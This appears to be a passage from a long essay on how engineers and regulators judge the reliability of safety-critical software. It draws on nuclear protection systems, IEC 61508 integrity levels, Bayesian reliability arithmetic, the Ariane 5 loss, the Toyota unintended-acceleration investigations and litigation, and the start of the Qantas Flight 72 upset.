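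So machine time was no real obstacle to testing Nuclear Electric's claim. It was harder to build a simulator that produced each kind of emergency about as often as the reactor would, and to judge every result correctly. An error in either would undermine the statistics. According to the study group, the inspectorate held that no test of this type had yet been proven well enough to settle a reliability figure.

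The study group found no objective principle for deciding whether the extra confidence was necessary, and recommended that regulators define what makes a safety case "adequate". The critics still seem to have had the stronger argument, because engineers have no formula for deriving a figure of 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 100 from good coding practice and a clean review. Random testing does have such a formula, and although its assumptions can be wrong, engineers can write them down and examine each one.

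### Production excellence and independent confidence-building

British practice for nuclear software now has two parts. For production excellence, the supplier shows that it built the software well and to recognised standards. For independent confidence-building measures, people independent of the supplier carry out additional tests and analyses. MathWorks' *EDF Assesses Nuclear Plant Software Safety with Formal Methods Using Polyspace* describes how the energy company EDF applies this practice. MathWorks sells one of the tools involved. The supplier has to satisfy IEC 61508, a general safety standard, and the nuclear standards IEC 60880 and IEC 62138. Independent static analysis is mandatory for Class 1 software, the class most important to safety, and expected for Class 2. For Class 1, EDF also uses a tool that tries to prove that the software has no run-time errors, such as division by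 zero.

The two parts correspond roughly to the two numbers in the updating rule. Good production lowers the chance that a fault is present before the independent checks begin. Those checks raise the chance of finding a fault that is present, if they catch faults the supplier's checks miss. An assessor who only rereads the supplier's evidence adds less assurance than the word "independent" suggests. At Sizewell B, Nuclear Electric's assessors used different techniques and produced new evidence, and part of their work became a separate line of argument in the safety case.

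Random testing has become more widely used since then. In 2011, the safety report for the UK EPR, the reactor design under construction at Hinkley Point C, gained a section on production excellence and independent confidence-building. The revision history in EDF Energy (2012) lists statistical testing as part of that section. The University of Bristol's *New statistical testing methods enhance confidence in software for safe nuclear energy* says that EDF Energy has incorporated the university's methods at its British plants. The university describes its own methods as empirical testing of the software's design that produces a defensible estimate of its reliability.

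Static analysis has also continued. According to Modern Power Systems' *Atkins to verify Hinkley Point C protection software*, the engineering firm Atkins was to check the new plant's protection software with MALPAS, in the largest formal proof yet attempted with that tool. Researchers are still studying how much weight each kind of evidence deserves. The consultancy Adelard's *Nuclear regulations in transition* mentions a current industry project on the balance between production excellence and other evidence.

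The inspectorate's successor is the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). Where reliability data is unavailable, ONR's principles call for a case-by-case demonstration that covers the technical issues and comparable precedents, with third-party assessment of complex items where warranted. ONR's *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* announces an updated common position agreed with seven foreign regulators. ONR also still favours hardware backups. It welcomed a hard-wired protection system in a newer reactor design because it would be independent of the main protection system. The hard-wired system has the higher safety class in that design.

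### Integrity levels, and the hours behind them

IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in general, and other industries have derived their own standards from it. Its second edition dates from 2010. It sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels, or SILs, each ten times more demanding than the one below. A system that acts only when called on has a limit on its probability of failure on demand, and one that works continuously has a limit on dangerous failures per hour. By the rule of three, supporting each limit by observation alone would take roughly the following amounts of failure-free operation at 95% confidence:

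| Level | Limit per demand | Clean demands needed | Limit per hour | Clean hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 | 30 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | 300 | 1 in 1 million | 3 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million |

Developers of new software usually reach a level differently, by following the techniques that the standard recommends for it. Nobody has shown that moving from one level's techniques to the next level's makes software ten times more reliable. Littlewood and colleagues call the effect of relaxing such requirements "in general unpredictable". They also cite data on software from the nuclear, chemical and aerospace industries in which most systems fell short of SIL 2 and many fell short of SIL 1. The comparison counted harmless failures, which makes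 the software look worse than it was, but unreported failures make it look better.

The proven-in-use argument is meant for existing products, such as an off-the-shelf controller that a company wants to use in a safety system. The company cannot show how the maker developed the controller, so it relies on the controller's operating record. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) sets out when the statistics behind such an argument hold. Each bug must cause failures only rarely, different bugs must act independently, and the environment must trigger them at random and at a steady average rate. Failures then follow a Poisson process, and the rule of three applies to operating hours as it does to trials.

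The record must therefore meet three requirements. The units must have operated in an environment typical of the intended use. Someone must have been able to observe every failure and must have recorded it. The record must also show how long each unit was in use, excluding idle periods.

Schäbe and Braband apply this to the Therac-25. They estimate that the machines had run for about 50,000 hours without an accident by the day before the first known overdose. The estimate seems to count every treatment as a full hour, yet it is still only a sixth of what SIL 1 requires. The later operating history would also have failed the requirement to record every failure, because AECL kept explaining the injuries away.

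The 2003 edition of EN 50129, the European standard for railway signalling electronics, recommended a much easier test. To show high confidence by use at SIL 3 and SIL 4, it recommended a million hours of operation and at least two years' experience. That edition, which was replaced in 2018, did not explain the figure. By the rule of three, a million hours without a failure support a failure rate below about 3 in a million per hour, which is only SIL 1 in the table. The recommendation makes sense if operating experience is one of several kinds of evidence, but on its own that experience would fall short of what SIL 4 requires by a factor of about 300.

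The statistical annex of IEC 61508, which gives a simple model for evaluating software from its past operation, has also been contentious. In 2015 Schäbe and Braband reported that a revision was under way. They argued that the mathematics is sound under quite general conditions, and that assessors must make sure those conditions hold.

Cars are a more promising case for arguments from use because there are so many of them. ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard whose second edition appeared in 2018, also allows a proven-in-use argument. A million cars, each driven for an hour a day, accumulate 365 million hours a year and would pass the SIL 4 figure in ten months. But those hours support the argument only if the software stays the same throughout and every relevant failure is reported.

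Aviation relies mostly on process. DO-178C (2011) defines levels of rigour, the highest being A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, count 71 objectives at level A, 69 at B, 62 at C and 26 at D. Some objectives concern coverage, meaning how much of the code the tests exercise. At level A the tests must run every statement, take every decision both ways, and show that each condition within a decision can change its outcome. Applicants may also offer a product's service history as evidence if that history is relevant and well documented.

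Code coverage helps find code that nobody has tested, but it is a poor measure of how many situations the tests have explored. A tester can execute every line of the Therac-25's editing routine without triggering its fatal bug, because the bug depended on when the lines ran. A program with full coverage is still only partly verified, since the tests run all of its code but in only a tiny sample of its possible states and timings.

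### Three billion hours

The usual target for catastrophic failures in civil aircraft is one in a billion per flight hour. Supporting that figure at 95% confidence takes three billion failure-free hours, by the rule of three. This would take one machine about 340,000 years, or a thousand machines running in parallel about 340 years, under realistic conditions throughout.

Two papers of 1993 made this limit well known. Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued that quantifying the reliability of life-critical real-time software at such levels is infeasible. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion by examining how well a failure-free record predicts future reliability. Suppose an assessor starts with no idea of the failure probability and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After k demands without failure, the probability of no failure in the next m is (k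 + 1) / (k + m + 1). If m equals k, this is almost exactly one half. On this evidence alone, a system that has run for a year without failing has about an even chance of running for another year without failing. To be nearly sure that it will run without failure for a long period, the assessor needs a failure-free record many times longer than that period, or some other reason for confidence.

Software can still be very reliable. Littlewood and colleagues note that aircraft software has run for many years on hundreds of aircraft without failing, but the industry learned this from operating the aircraft after certification.

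### Worst-case arithmetic with limited beliefs

The "other reason for confidence" can enter the calculation as a prior probability, but assessors can rarely justify a full prior, which would state how likely every possible failure probability is. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the few beliefs that the evidence supports, then takes the most pessimistic answer that any prior consistent with those beliefs could give.

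The simplest useful belief is that the software may have no relevant fault. Rushby and colleagues think the objectives in DO-178C provide confidence in this. Assessors do not expect to find faults at that stage, and would doubt the whole development if they did, so extra checks must serve to make them more confident that none exist. The chance of surviving any number of flights then never falls below the probability that the software has no relevant fault, as the formula from Bloomfield and Rushby showed.

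Take 1,000 programs, each developed so well that an assessor gives it a 90% chance of being free of faults. The assessor has no idea how often the faulty ones would fail. All of them have now come through 1,000 demands, and the question is whether they will survive 1,000 more. If the faults strike very often, the tests have already exposed them. If they strike very rarely, they will probably stay quiet for another 1,000 demands. The worst case lies in between, at about one failure in 1,400 demands:

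- 900 programs are free of faults and pass everything.
- Of the 100 faulty ones, about 49 survive the first 1,000 demands.
- About 24 of those 49 survive the next 1,000 as well.

That leaves 949 programs after the first run and 924 after the second, so a program that survives the first run has a 924/949, or 97.4%, chance of surviving the second. No belief about the faulty programs gives a lower figure. With a 50% chance that the program is fault-free, the same calculation gives 83%. Without any belief that the program may be fault-free, the calculation gives nothing useful, because the worst case can be arbitrarily close to zero.

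The 90% figure is the weak point. Rushby and colleagues propose asking certifiers questions such as how many of 100 systems that met a given group of objectives would ever fail because of flawed detailed requirements. Another method is to count how many certified systems have never failed. They acknowledge that both methods have weaknesses, and their paper proposes experiments rather than reporting results.

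Assessors who would never call a program perfect can start with some confidence that it meets an engineering goal stricter than the official requirement. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) takes this approach. Suppose the requirement is at most 1 failure in 1,000 demands and the goal is at most 1 in 10,000. The worst-case prior places the favourable belief exactly at the goal and the rest just above the required failure rate, where a bad system is hardest to distinguish from a good one. With 90% initial confidence that the software meets the goal, about 2,700 demands without a failure are enough for 99% confidence that it meets the requirement. With 50% initial confidence it takes about 5,100, and with 10% about 7,500.

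Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, give a general solution for predicting how software will perform on future demands, including cases where it has already failed. Their examples show how much an apparently harmless prior can reduce the testing required. An assessor who treats all failure probabilities as equally likely needs 4,602 failure-free demands before claiming a 99% chance that the next 46 will also be failure-free. But the assessor may be able to defend only two facts about that prior: a one-in-a-million chance that the failure probability is below one in a million, and a 1-in-10,000 chance that it is below 1 in 10,000. The worst case consistent with those two facts requires 46,861 failure-free demands. The difference of about 42,000 comes from the parts of the prior that the assessor could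 not justify.

One failure raises the required total to 9,229 demands with the full prior and to 52,320 with the partial one. In the version with two facts, if the stricter beliefs do not reach below about 1 in 4,600, a single failure makes the claim impossible to support, however long the software then runs without failing. This follows from taking the assessor's ignorance literally, because a failure makes a very high failure rate plausible if nothing in the evidence excludes it.

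All these figures assume that the demands are independent. Salako and Zhao relax this assumption because failures in control systems often cluster. The inputs may stay in a region that the program handles badly, or the first failure may corrupt its memory. They find that if the assessor starts with too little confidence, further tests without failures eventually lower confidence that the system is reliable enough. A good system produces long runs without failures, but so can a bad system whose failures cluster, and isolated failures would have been evidence against clustering.

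### Whether software has a failure rate at all

Some engineers think these calculations rest on a mistake. Software doesn't wear out, and given the same inputs, timings and internal state, a program either always fails or never does, so there seems to be nothing random for a failure rate to describe. Schäbe and Braband defend the statistics but partly agree with this view, insisting that only physical systems fail, not software. The critics say that a number like 1 in 10,000 is falsely precise because nobody has measured what it describes, and that engineers should focus on finding hazards and designing them out.

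Littlewood and colleagues reply that although the program is deterministic, the arrival of inputs that make it fail is uncertain. Nobody knows exactly which inputs a reactor will send to its protection system in the next emergency, or which untried inputs would expose a fault, since engineers would fix any fault they knew about. Probability is the ordinary way to describe this uncertainty. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that a plant's safety case can set a probabilistic target for a subsystem even if hardware failures, human errors and design faults can all make it fail.

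This reply refutes the claim that probability has no place here, but it gives less support to specific numbers. A failure rate belongs to a program together with the stream of inputs it receives, and the critics are right that people tend to forget the inputs when they write "SIL 3 controller" on a data sheet, as if reliability were a property of the device alone. Some failures also come from inputs that the designers judged impossible. A test generator built on the same judgement will never produce those inputs, so no number of random tests from it will detect these failures.

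### New surroundings and new versions

An input of this kind destroyed the European rocket Ariane 5 on its first flight, on 4 June 1996. The rocket reused the guidance unit and its software from Ariane 4. To save computing time, the programmers had left some variables unprotected against overflow. One of these was related to sideways motion, and they left it unprotected because its value could not become large enough to overflow on Ariane 4. Ariane 5 accelerated sideways much harder, and the conversion of that number failed. The main and backup computers both shut down, and the autopilot treated their diagnostic messages as flight data.

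The project had cut back on testing because of the unit's record. Schäbe and Braband assume that the component had worked on all 116 Ariane 4 missions, since the three losses among them had other causes, and that each mission lasted about an hour. That gives 116 hours of operation, while SIL 1 requires 300,000. Even ten million successful Ariane 4 flights would have provided no evidence against this failure on Ariane 5, because none would have included the motion that caused it. The programmers' original reasoning was correct, since the value could not overflow on Ariane 4, the rocket they wrote the code for. The project needed to check that reasoning again when the rocket changed, and reading the assumption behind it would have been a better check than counting flights.

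Schäbe and Braband say that a component with a corrected bug usually has to count as a different component, so its failure-free hours start again from zero. Even a one-line repair can have effects anywhere in a program. Engineers who find a failure during testing often fix the fault and restart the count in the same way. Salako and Muhammad cite work by Littlewood and David Wright showing that it is more cautious to keep the failure on the record and assume that the repair made no difference. Restarting discards the information that the development process let at least one fault through. With the full prior, a failure on the hundredth demand means that the more cautious approach requires about 9,100 further failure-free demands, while restarting requires only 4,602.

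Even that rule is cautious only if the repair did not make the program worse. To show that it didn't, engineers need evidence of which parts of the program the change can affect and which earlier tests and proofs still apply. For the protection systems at the Darlington nuclear station in Canada, assessors judged it infeasible to show that changes would not harm reliability, so the station could not get approval to modify the software after commissioning. This led to serious costs over the plant's life.

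## Toyota's electronic throttle, which NASA searched without finding a cause

British inspectors would not let Sizewell B's software run until its operator had made an acceptable safety case, whereas American car makers certify their own vehicles and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) usually looks for a defect only after complaints arrive. Between 2000 and 2010, NHTSA received 9,698 reports of unintended acceleration, almost a third of them involving Toyotas. Toyota recalled millions of cars in 2009 and 2010 because their accelerator pedals could stick or catch on a floor mat, but many of the reports fitted neither explanation. The electronic throttle was another suspected cause, and in 2010 NHTSA asked NASA's engineers to examine it.

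NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011) describes how the engineers investigated whether the throttle system had weaknesses that could cause unintended acceleration, and whether these could realistically do so in everyday driving. In older cars, a cable ran from the accelerator pedal to the throttle valve, which controls how much air reaches the engine. From the 2002 model year, sensors on the Camry's pedal sent its position to a computer, which used a motor to set how far the valve opened.

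### Six cars that would not misbehave

Of the reports, 831 concerned Camrys with this system. More than half described events of unknown cause in which the car accelerated so hard that, if the electronics were to blame, the throttle must have opened at least 25 degrees beyond idle. Drivers often said the brakes could not control the car. Typically the acceleration came without warning, lasted from seconds to minutes, left no fault code or physical evidence, and did not happen again. An intermittent fault would produce this pattern, as the engineers noted, but so would a driver briefly pressing the wrong pedal.

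NHTSA bought six Camrys of model years 2002, 2003, 2004 and 2007 from people who had complained, but the engineers did most of their design and software analysis on the 2005 four-cylinder model. The owner of one 2004 car said the same failure had happened ten times, which should have made that car a better subject than most. Even so, the report's first finding, F-1, is that the team identified no Toyota that could naturally and repeatedly reproduce a large unintended throttle opening.

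Electromagnetic interference was an obvious possible cause because it can disturb electronics without damaging them. The engineers ran all six cars on rollers in radio fields of 100 to 250 volts per metre, compared with about 30 in typical certification tests. Some engines slowed or stalled, but no throttle opened. In a separate test, the engineers pulled both pedal-sensor wires out of the car's wiring bundle and injected a strong signal directly into them, and the engine sped up. They considered this signal far stronger than anything a driver would encounter. These tests were a good search for a weakness to radio interference because the engineers exaggerated the suspected cause instead of waiting for it to appear.

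### How far someone would have to drive

NASA put the typical reporting rate for unintended acceleration at about one report per 1.4 billion miles. If events happen at random and at that rate, cars would have to drive 4.2 billion miles (3 × 1.4 billion, by the rule of three) for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A thousand cars driving day and night at 60 miles an hour would take eight years to cover that distance.

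Toyota reported 35 million miles of system testing between 2005 and 2010. If events occur once per 1.4 billion miles, those tests had about a 2.5% chance of including one. By the updating rule, finding nothing would lower a 30% probability of a throttle fault to 29.5%. Toyota also reported 11 million hours of testing on separate software modules, but such tests provide little evidence about faults that arise when modules run together.

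The figure of 1.4 billion miles is based on reports to the regulator, and a driver who recovers control may never file one. If drivers report only one event in ten, an event happens every 140 million miles and the required distance falls to 420 million miles. But many reports describe trapped pedals, driver error or a car working as designed. If only one report in ten involves an electronic fault, and drivers report every such fault, the required distance rises to 42 billion miles.

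Publicity also affects the number of complaints. Complaints about Toyotas rose in 2004 when the press covered an NHTSA investigation, and again around the recalls and congressional hearings of 2009 and 2010. Complaints about other makes also rose after news about Toyota. The engineers found no general increase when Toyota introduced the electronic throttle. Complaints rose slightly for some models, fell slightly for others and did not change for the rest. This is only weak evidence against the throttle as a frequent cause, because the engineers considered the complaint data too flawed for accurate estimates of rates or trends.

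### Two hypothetical routes and a tin whisker

The engineers had no car that reliably reproduced the problem, and the complaints involved different pedals, throttles and computers, so they concentrated on the design. They looked for ways the electronics could open the throttle wide without setting a trouble code, the record a car stores when it detects a fault, and found two. In the first, two electrical faults in the pedal sensors together produce the same signals as a driver pressing the pedal. In the second, the main processor's software opens the throttle by itself while still running the engine properly, and the monitoring processor does not detect the error.

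A defective pedal from a complainant's car showed that the first of the two electrical faults could occur. A tin whisker, a thin conducting crystal that can grow from tin plating, had connected the two sensor outputs through a resistance of 248 ohms. Another whisker of similar length had grown nearby without touching anything. The engineers also found whiskers in similar places in pedals that had not failed.

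They then reproduced the short circuit in a 2005 Camry. If it appeared while the car was moving, the computer set a trouble code, lit a warning lamp and limited the throttle. The computer set no code if the short appeared while the car was off and the driver started the engine with the pedal partly pressed. Pushing the pedal slowly then produced a jumpy response and could open the throttle fully. Releasing the pedal closed the throttle every time, so the whisker could not explain a car that kept accelerating with nobody's foot on the pedal.

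The suspected failure required a second fault with the right resistance at the right time. The engineers reasoned that if such pairs were common, single faults would be even more common, and most of those would set a trouble code. Warranty records did not show the extra codes this would produce. NHTSA also checked 188 sets of data from cars that were the subject of complaints and found no proof that the second fault was occurring. The lack of evidence mattered because the suspected failure should usually have left some.

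### Four months with the source code

The second route was much harder to investigate. From mid-April to mid-August 2010, a software team examined more than 280,000 lines of code in offices that Toyota controlled. The team also had access to the designs and could question Toyota's engineers daily. The software appendix to NASA's *Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* describes the search and its limits in detail.

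The team ran three static analysers, Coverity, CodeSonar and Uno, because in their experience the warnings from such tools have "remarkably little overlap". They also used Spin, a model checker, which explores every possible sequence of events in a simplified model of a program. Spin found some potential problems, but all required unrealistic delays and none led to unintended acceleration. Other team members built mathematical models of the throttle, pedal and cruise control and tested these against the car.

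The team used a tool called aiT to calculate the longest time each piece of code could take to run. The tool could not handle several tasks running at once, and its model of the processor was only approximate because Toyota treated the details as a trade secret. It could not analyse any of the sample functions automatically, so the team had to supply information by hand. They left one of these functions out of the timing analysis because it was recursive, meaning it could call itself through other functions. They traced its path manually, but did not analyse the other recursive parts of the program.

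In mid-July, about a month before the study ended, the team began building an executable version of the complete Toyota program for automated testing. This version left out the car's operating system, and the team had time to get only preliminary results. They had earlier ruled timing margins out of scope, and they could not observe activity inside the engine computer's hardware.

In finding F-10, the team reported finding no software defects that would by themselves cause unintended acceleration, "with the tools utilized during the course of this study". Those tools were good at detecting common coding errors but much weaker at detecting faults that involved the operating system or several tasks at once, the kind that had killed patients treated with the Therac-25.

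The car could not record the state of its software before an event. Even a restart of the main processor left no record, and it lasted about a tenth of a second, too short for a driver to notice.

### The secretary's "Period"

NASA's engineers found no electronic cause for the large throttle openings in the complaints, and they concluded that the electronics were not a likely cause. But they did not rule the electronics out. They wrote that no reasonable amount of analysis or testing could prove a modern car's electronics and software free of errors, so the lack of proof that the throttle had caused an event "does not vindicate the system".

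Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood presented the results on 8 February 2011 and said, "There is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas. Period." The report does not support that degree of certainty. NASA's engineers had described two ways the electronics could produce such an event, and for the software route they had only failed to find an example.

Even the NASA team's claim about likelihood deserves less confidence for software than for the pedal sensors, because the evidence on the pedals included warranty data from a large fleet of cars. The evidence on the software came mostly from a code search that relied on what Toyota had told the team about the computer.

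### Premises that came from Toyota

In October 2013 an Oklahoma jury heard *Bookout v. Toyota*. Jean Bookout's 2005 Camry had crashed at the end of a highway exit ramp in 2007, injuring her and killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. Michael Barr, an embedded software consultant, testified as an expert for the plaintiffs. He and his colleagues had studied Toyota's code in a secure room over about 18 months, building on NASA's work. *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, the slides for his testimony, disputes several facts that NASA's analysis relied on.

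| Subject | NASA's account | Barr's account |
|---|---|---|
| Memory errors | Hardware corrects single flipped bits and detects double ones | The main processor's memory had no such protection |
| The stack, where running functions keep temporary data | Toyota's tool gave a maximum of 41% of the space available | Use could reach 94%, before counting recursion |
| Backup copies of data | Software keeps several copies of throttle control variables | Toyota did not copy the throttle command or key operating-system data |
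| Watchdog timer, which restarts the processor unless software keeps resetting it | The lowest-priority task resets the timer, so a blocked program triggers a restart | A timer interrupt resets it, so it misses the death of most tasks |
| Monitor chip | A second processor checks the first | Neither Toyota nor NASA had reviewed its code |

NASA's team knew that the stack figure was doubtful. According to the appendix, the tool that produced it could not account for recursion, so Toyota had allocated more than twice the calculated space. Toyota also argued that an overflow would probably cause a restart, and that no restart had occurred during testing. Barr said that the calculation also wrongly omitted about 350 functions and the space the operating system needs to switch between tasks. His own figure of 94% leaves a small margin, so it does not show that the stack overflowed.

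Barr overstated the disagreement with NASA about backup copies. According to his slides, NASA believed that Toyota always copied critical variables. The body of NASA's report says that Toyota copied "a subset" of the data, although its summary says without qualification that copies protected the throttle control variables. A Toyota witness named Ishii testified that the company did not receive the monitor chip's source code. The claim that NASA did not receive it either comes from Barr.

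False premises like these can make a search much weaker without anyone noticing. The team chose which parts of the code to test on real cars partly by asking whether anything could corrupt the data involved, and reported that they could not demonstrate corruption inside the software. They also cited error correction as one of the protections against bits flipped by cosmic rays. If the memory had no error correction, they dismissed such bit flips too easily.

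To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the team had expected its search to find 80% of the software faults that could open the throttle. If half of those faults involved memory corruption, and a false premise kept the search from finding any of them, the true detection probability would be 40%. If the team had put the probability of such a fault at 30% before the search, finding nothing should have lowered it to 20%, but the team would have calculated 8%.

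### How "Task X" could stop unnoticed

Barr's explanation centred on one of the 24 tasks that the main processor's software was supposed to keep running at all times. He called it Task X, and said that its death could open the throttle as follows:

1. The operating system keeps a record in memory of which tasks should run. A hardware error or a software bug flips a bit in that record, and Task X stops.
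2. Task X normally reads the pedal and calculates how far the throttle should open, updating this value every eight thousandths of a second. Now nothing updates it. The last value remains, unless the same corruption changes it too.
3. A separate motor control task is still running. It keeps reading the value and holding the throttle open, whatever the driver does with the accelerator or the cruise control.
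4. The five fail-safe modes that NASA described are also part of Task X, so they stop with it. So does the code that sets most of the trouble codes.
5. The watchdog does not restart the processor, because its timer is still being reset.
6. The monitor chip compares brake signals and can cut the throttle when the driver presses or releases the brake. If the driver's foot was already on the brake when the task died, the chip acts only after the driver takes the foot off completely.
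7. When the driver restarts the car, the program reloads and works normally, and there is no record of the failure.

The second step addresses an argument in NASA's report. The engineers reasoned that a corrupted value could explain the complaints only if it persisted, and that the software replaced most control data within 16 milliseconds. This protection works only while the task that supplies the new value is running.

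NASA's summary of the software route listed several conditions that all had to hold at once: the fuel cut-off would be inactive, software would keep resetting the watchdog, the hardware would report no memory error and the monitor chip would detect nothing. The list makes the event look like a remarkable coincidence because a reader may treat the conditions as independent and multiply their probabilities, though NASA's engineers did not. Four independent conditions that each hold one time in 100 coincide once in 100 million. But Barr argued that the design already met the last three conditions and that the death of Task X satisfied the first. If one fault satisfies all the conditions, the event is as common as that fault.

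Other experts for the plaintiffs tested the idea on cars. They stopped Task X in a Camry with its cruise control set to 68 miles an hour. The car accelerated past 90, and no fail-safe acted for 30 seconds. When they stopped each of the 24 tasks in turn, the system failed to detect the loss of 15 of them in at least one test, and the watchdog detected only one.

These tests support Barr's criticism of the safety features because they show directly what the features did after a task died. They cannot show that Task X died in Bookout's car, because the testers supplied the fault themselves, just as AECL's engineers had supplied the false switch signal after the Hamilton overdose. Barr's slides give no estimate of how often a task would die in normal driving, which is needed to judge how many accidents the mechanism could explain.

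### The case against his explanation

Barr told the jury that he could not identify the specific defect with complete certainty. He thought it more likely than not that Task X had stopped running without being detected, and he reached this opinion largely by elimination. Photographs showed no sign that a floor mat had trapped the pedal, and inspections found no mechanical problem. A witness described an alert driver using the brakes. Another expert calculated that the car should have stopped in a shorter distance if the throttle had been closed.

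Toyota's expert replied that the throttle system had several layers of protection, including the monitor chip's brake check. The company denied that its electronics caused such events, and it could point out that nobody had shown a customer's car doing this without an engineer first introducing a fault. Outsiders cannot easily settle the dispute because the source code and the detailed reports behind the slides are confidential.

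The brake check also limits the theory. If Task X dies while the driver's foot is off the brake, pressing the brake should trigger the check and cut the throttle. A long, uncontrollable acceleration therefore requires the driver to be touching the brake already when the task dies, and to keep some pressure on it afterwards. Barr thought this plausible because many people who pump the brakes never fully release the pedal. But this requirement makes the sequence rarer, and it does not fit complaints in which the acceleration began before the driver braked.

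Many engineers also doubted that the engine of a sound Camry could overpower its brakes. When *Car and Driver* held the throttle of a V6 Camry fully open at 70 miles an hour in 2009, the brakes stopped the car in 190 feet, only 16 feet more than with the throttle closed. Stopping is much harder if the driver pumps the brake pedal, because an open throttle prevents the power assistance from recovering between presses. NHTSA's tests showed that a V6 Camry at up to 30 miles an hour, with its throttle open to 35 degrees and no assistance left, would still slow reasonably hard if the driver pressed the brake with 112 pounds of force. Some drivers might not be able to press that hard in an emergency.

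If the brakes did work, the driver of a runaway car was most likely pressing the accelerator. NHTSA had reached that conclusion in 1989 after an earlier wave of complaints, mostly about cars without electronic throttles. It reasoned that if investigators found no evidence of a stuck throttle or a cruise control fault, the driver must have pressed the wrong pedal. This argument by elimination made no allowance for causes other than these three.

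By 2010 there was better evidence. NHTSA examined data recorders from 58 Toyotas whose drivers blamed unintended acceleration for a crash, and in 35 of them the recorder showed no braking. If the recorders were accurate, those drivers were mistaken about what their feet were doing. However, NASA did not study how reliable the recorders were. A 2005 Camry's recorder also kept no data from before a crash, so it could not have settled Bookout's case.

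NASA's review of earlier research concluded that pressing the wrong pedal causes some of these events, but nobody can say accurately how many. I don't expect vehicle inspections to help much, because pressing the wrong pedal leaves as little trace in a car as a software task that stops running. Pedal error probably explains more of the complaints than software does, given the recorder data and the fact that reports did not generally rise when Toyota changed its throttles. A rare software fault could still account for a few.

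### What the reviewers, the jury and the prosecutors decided

In January 2012 a National Academies committee published a review, *The Safety Promise and Challenge of Automotive Electronics*. The committee considered NHTSA justified in closing its investigation of Toyota's throttle, but was troubled that the agency could not convincingly answer questions about electronics without NASA's help. It also explained that federal standards set requirements for performance and manufacturers choose how to meet them. NHTSA's investigators look for signs of a defect and do not test whether a manufacturer has proved a system sound, so closing an investigation means that they did not find enough evidence of a defect. NASA's engineers had recommended that NHTSA consider the kind of controls on safety-critical functions that railways, aerospace, the military and medicine already use.

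In October 2013, the *Bookout* jury found that Toyota had acted with reckless disregard and awarded $1.5 million each to Bookout and Schwarz's family. Toyota disagreed with the verdict but settled before the jury could set punitive damages, so no higher court reviewed the evidence. The verdict established Toyota's liability for one crash, but it did not identify a bug and could not show that software had caused any of the other reported events.

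In March 2014 Toyota agreed to pay $1.2 billion to end a federal criminal investigation. It admitted misleading consumers about floor mats that could trap the accelerator and pedals that could stick. The settlement concerned those two mechanical problems, so it does not prove that the electronics were faulty, although people sometimes cite it as proof. It is good evidence that Toyota's public statements about safety were unreliable, which is a reason to check independently what the company told NASA.

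### Who has to prove what

NASA and the *Bookout* jury can both have reached reasonable conclusions, because they were answering different questions under different standards. In an American civil case, the plaintiff normally has to show that a claim is more likely true than not. Many American courts also let a jury infer a defect without identifying it, if defects ordinarily cause that kind of accident and the evidence does not show that something else was the sole cause.

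Suppose jurors initially assign a 40% probability to an electronic fault, 40% to driver error and 20% to a mechanical fault. A mechanical inspection with a detection probability of 0.9 finds nothing. The probabilities of an electronic fault and driver error each rise to about 49%, so the plaintiff has not yet proved her case. If the jurors then hear evidence of braking that is twice as likely under an electronic fault as under either alternative, the probability of an electronic fault rises to about 66%. That is enough for the plaintiff to win, even though nobody has found the fault and there is still a one-in-three chance of another cause. A safety engineer would not accept the same figure as grounds for excluding the driver.

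European law will soon make such cases easier to bring. Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on product liability expressly covers software and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Under Article 10, the injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link. But a court must presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence as required, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage. Once a defect is established, the court must also presume that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of that defect.

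A further presumption suits disputes over complex software. If technical or scientific complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove even after disclosure, the court must presume it once the claimant shows that it is likely. The claimant does not have to find the faulty line of code, but must show more than a possibility that one exists.

The defendant may rebut any of these presumptions. A maker that does so by citing its own search that found no fault should have to show how likely the search was to find the alleged fault, and let the other side's experts check the facts about the hardware that the search relied on.

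## Two Airbus upsets in which the trigger could not be reproduced

Bookout's 2005 Camry kept no record of what its electronics did before it crashed. An airliner's flight data recorder stores hundreds of measurements throughout a flight, so investigators can sometimes identify the component that failed even if it passes every test afterwards. This happened after two upsets, or sudden unintended movements, in which the evidence pointed to a particular computer. In 2008 an Airbus A330 pitched nose-down on its way from Singapore to Perth, and in 2025 an A320 did the same on its way from Mexico to New Jersey. Airbus changed the aircraft even though nobody has shown what triggered either failure.

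### How two false readings got past the filter

The first case is Qantas Flight 72, which the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) investigated for three years. The ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011) traces the start of the sequence to one of the aircraft's three air data inertial reference units (ADIRUs), which supply other systems with the aircraft's speed, altitude, attitude and angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air). On 7 October 2008, at 37,000 feet, that unit began sending spikes, or brief false values, in all its flight data. Two minutes later the aircraft pitched down so hard that people hit the ceiling. A second, smaller pitch-down followed less than three minutes after that. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured, 12 of them seriously.

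A wing stalls if its angle of attack is too high, so the flight-control computers push the nose down when they detect a dangerous angle. The true angle was about 2 degrees, but the spikes showed about 50. Each of the three main flight-control computers received a value from all three units and normally used the average of the first two. It filtered out bad data as follows:

1. If one unit's value stayed far from the median of the three for more than a second, the computer ignored that unit for the rest of the flight.
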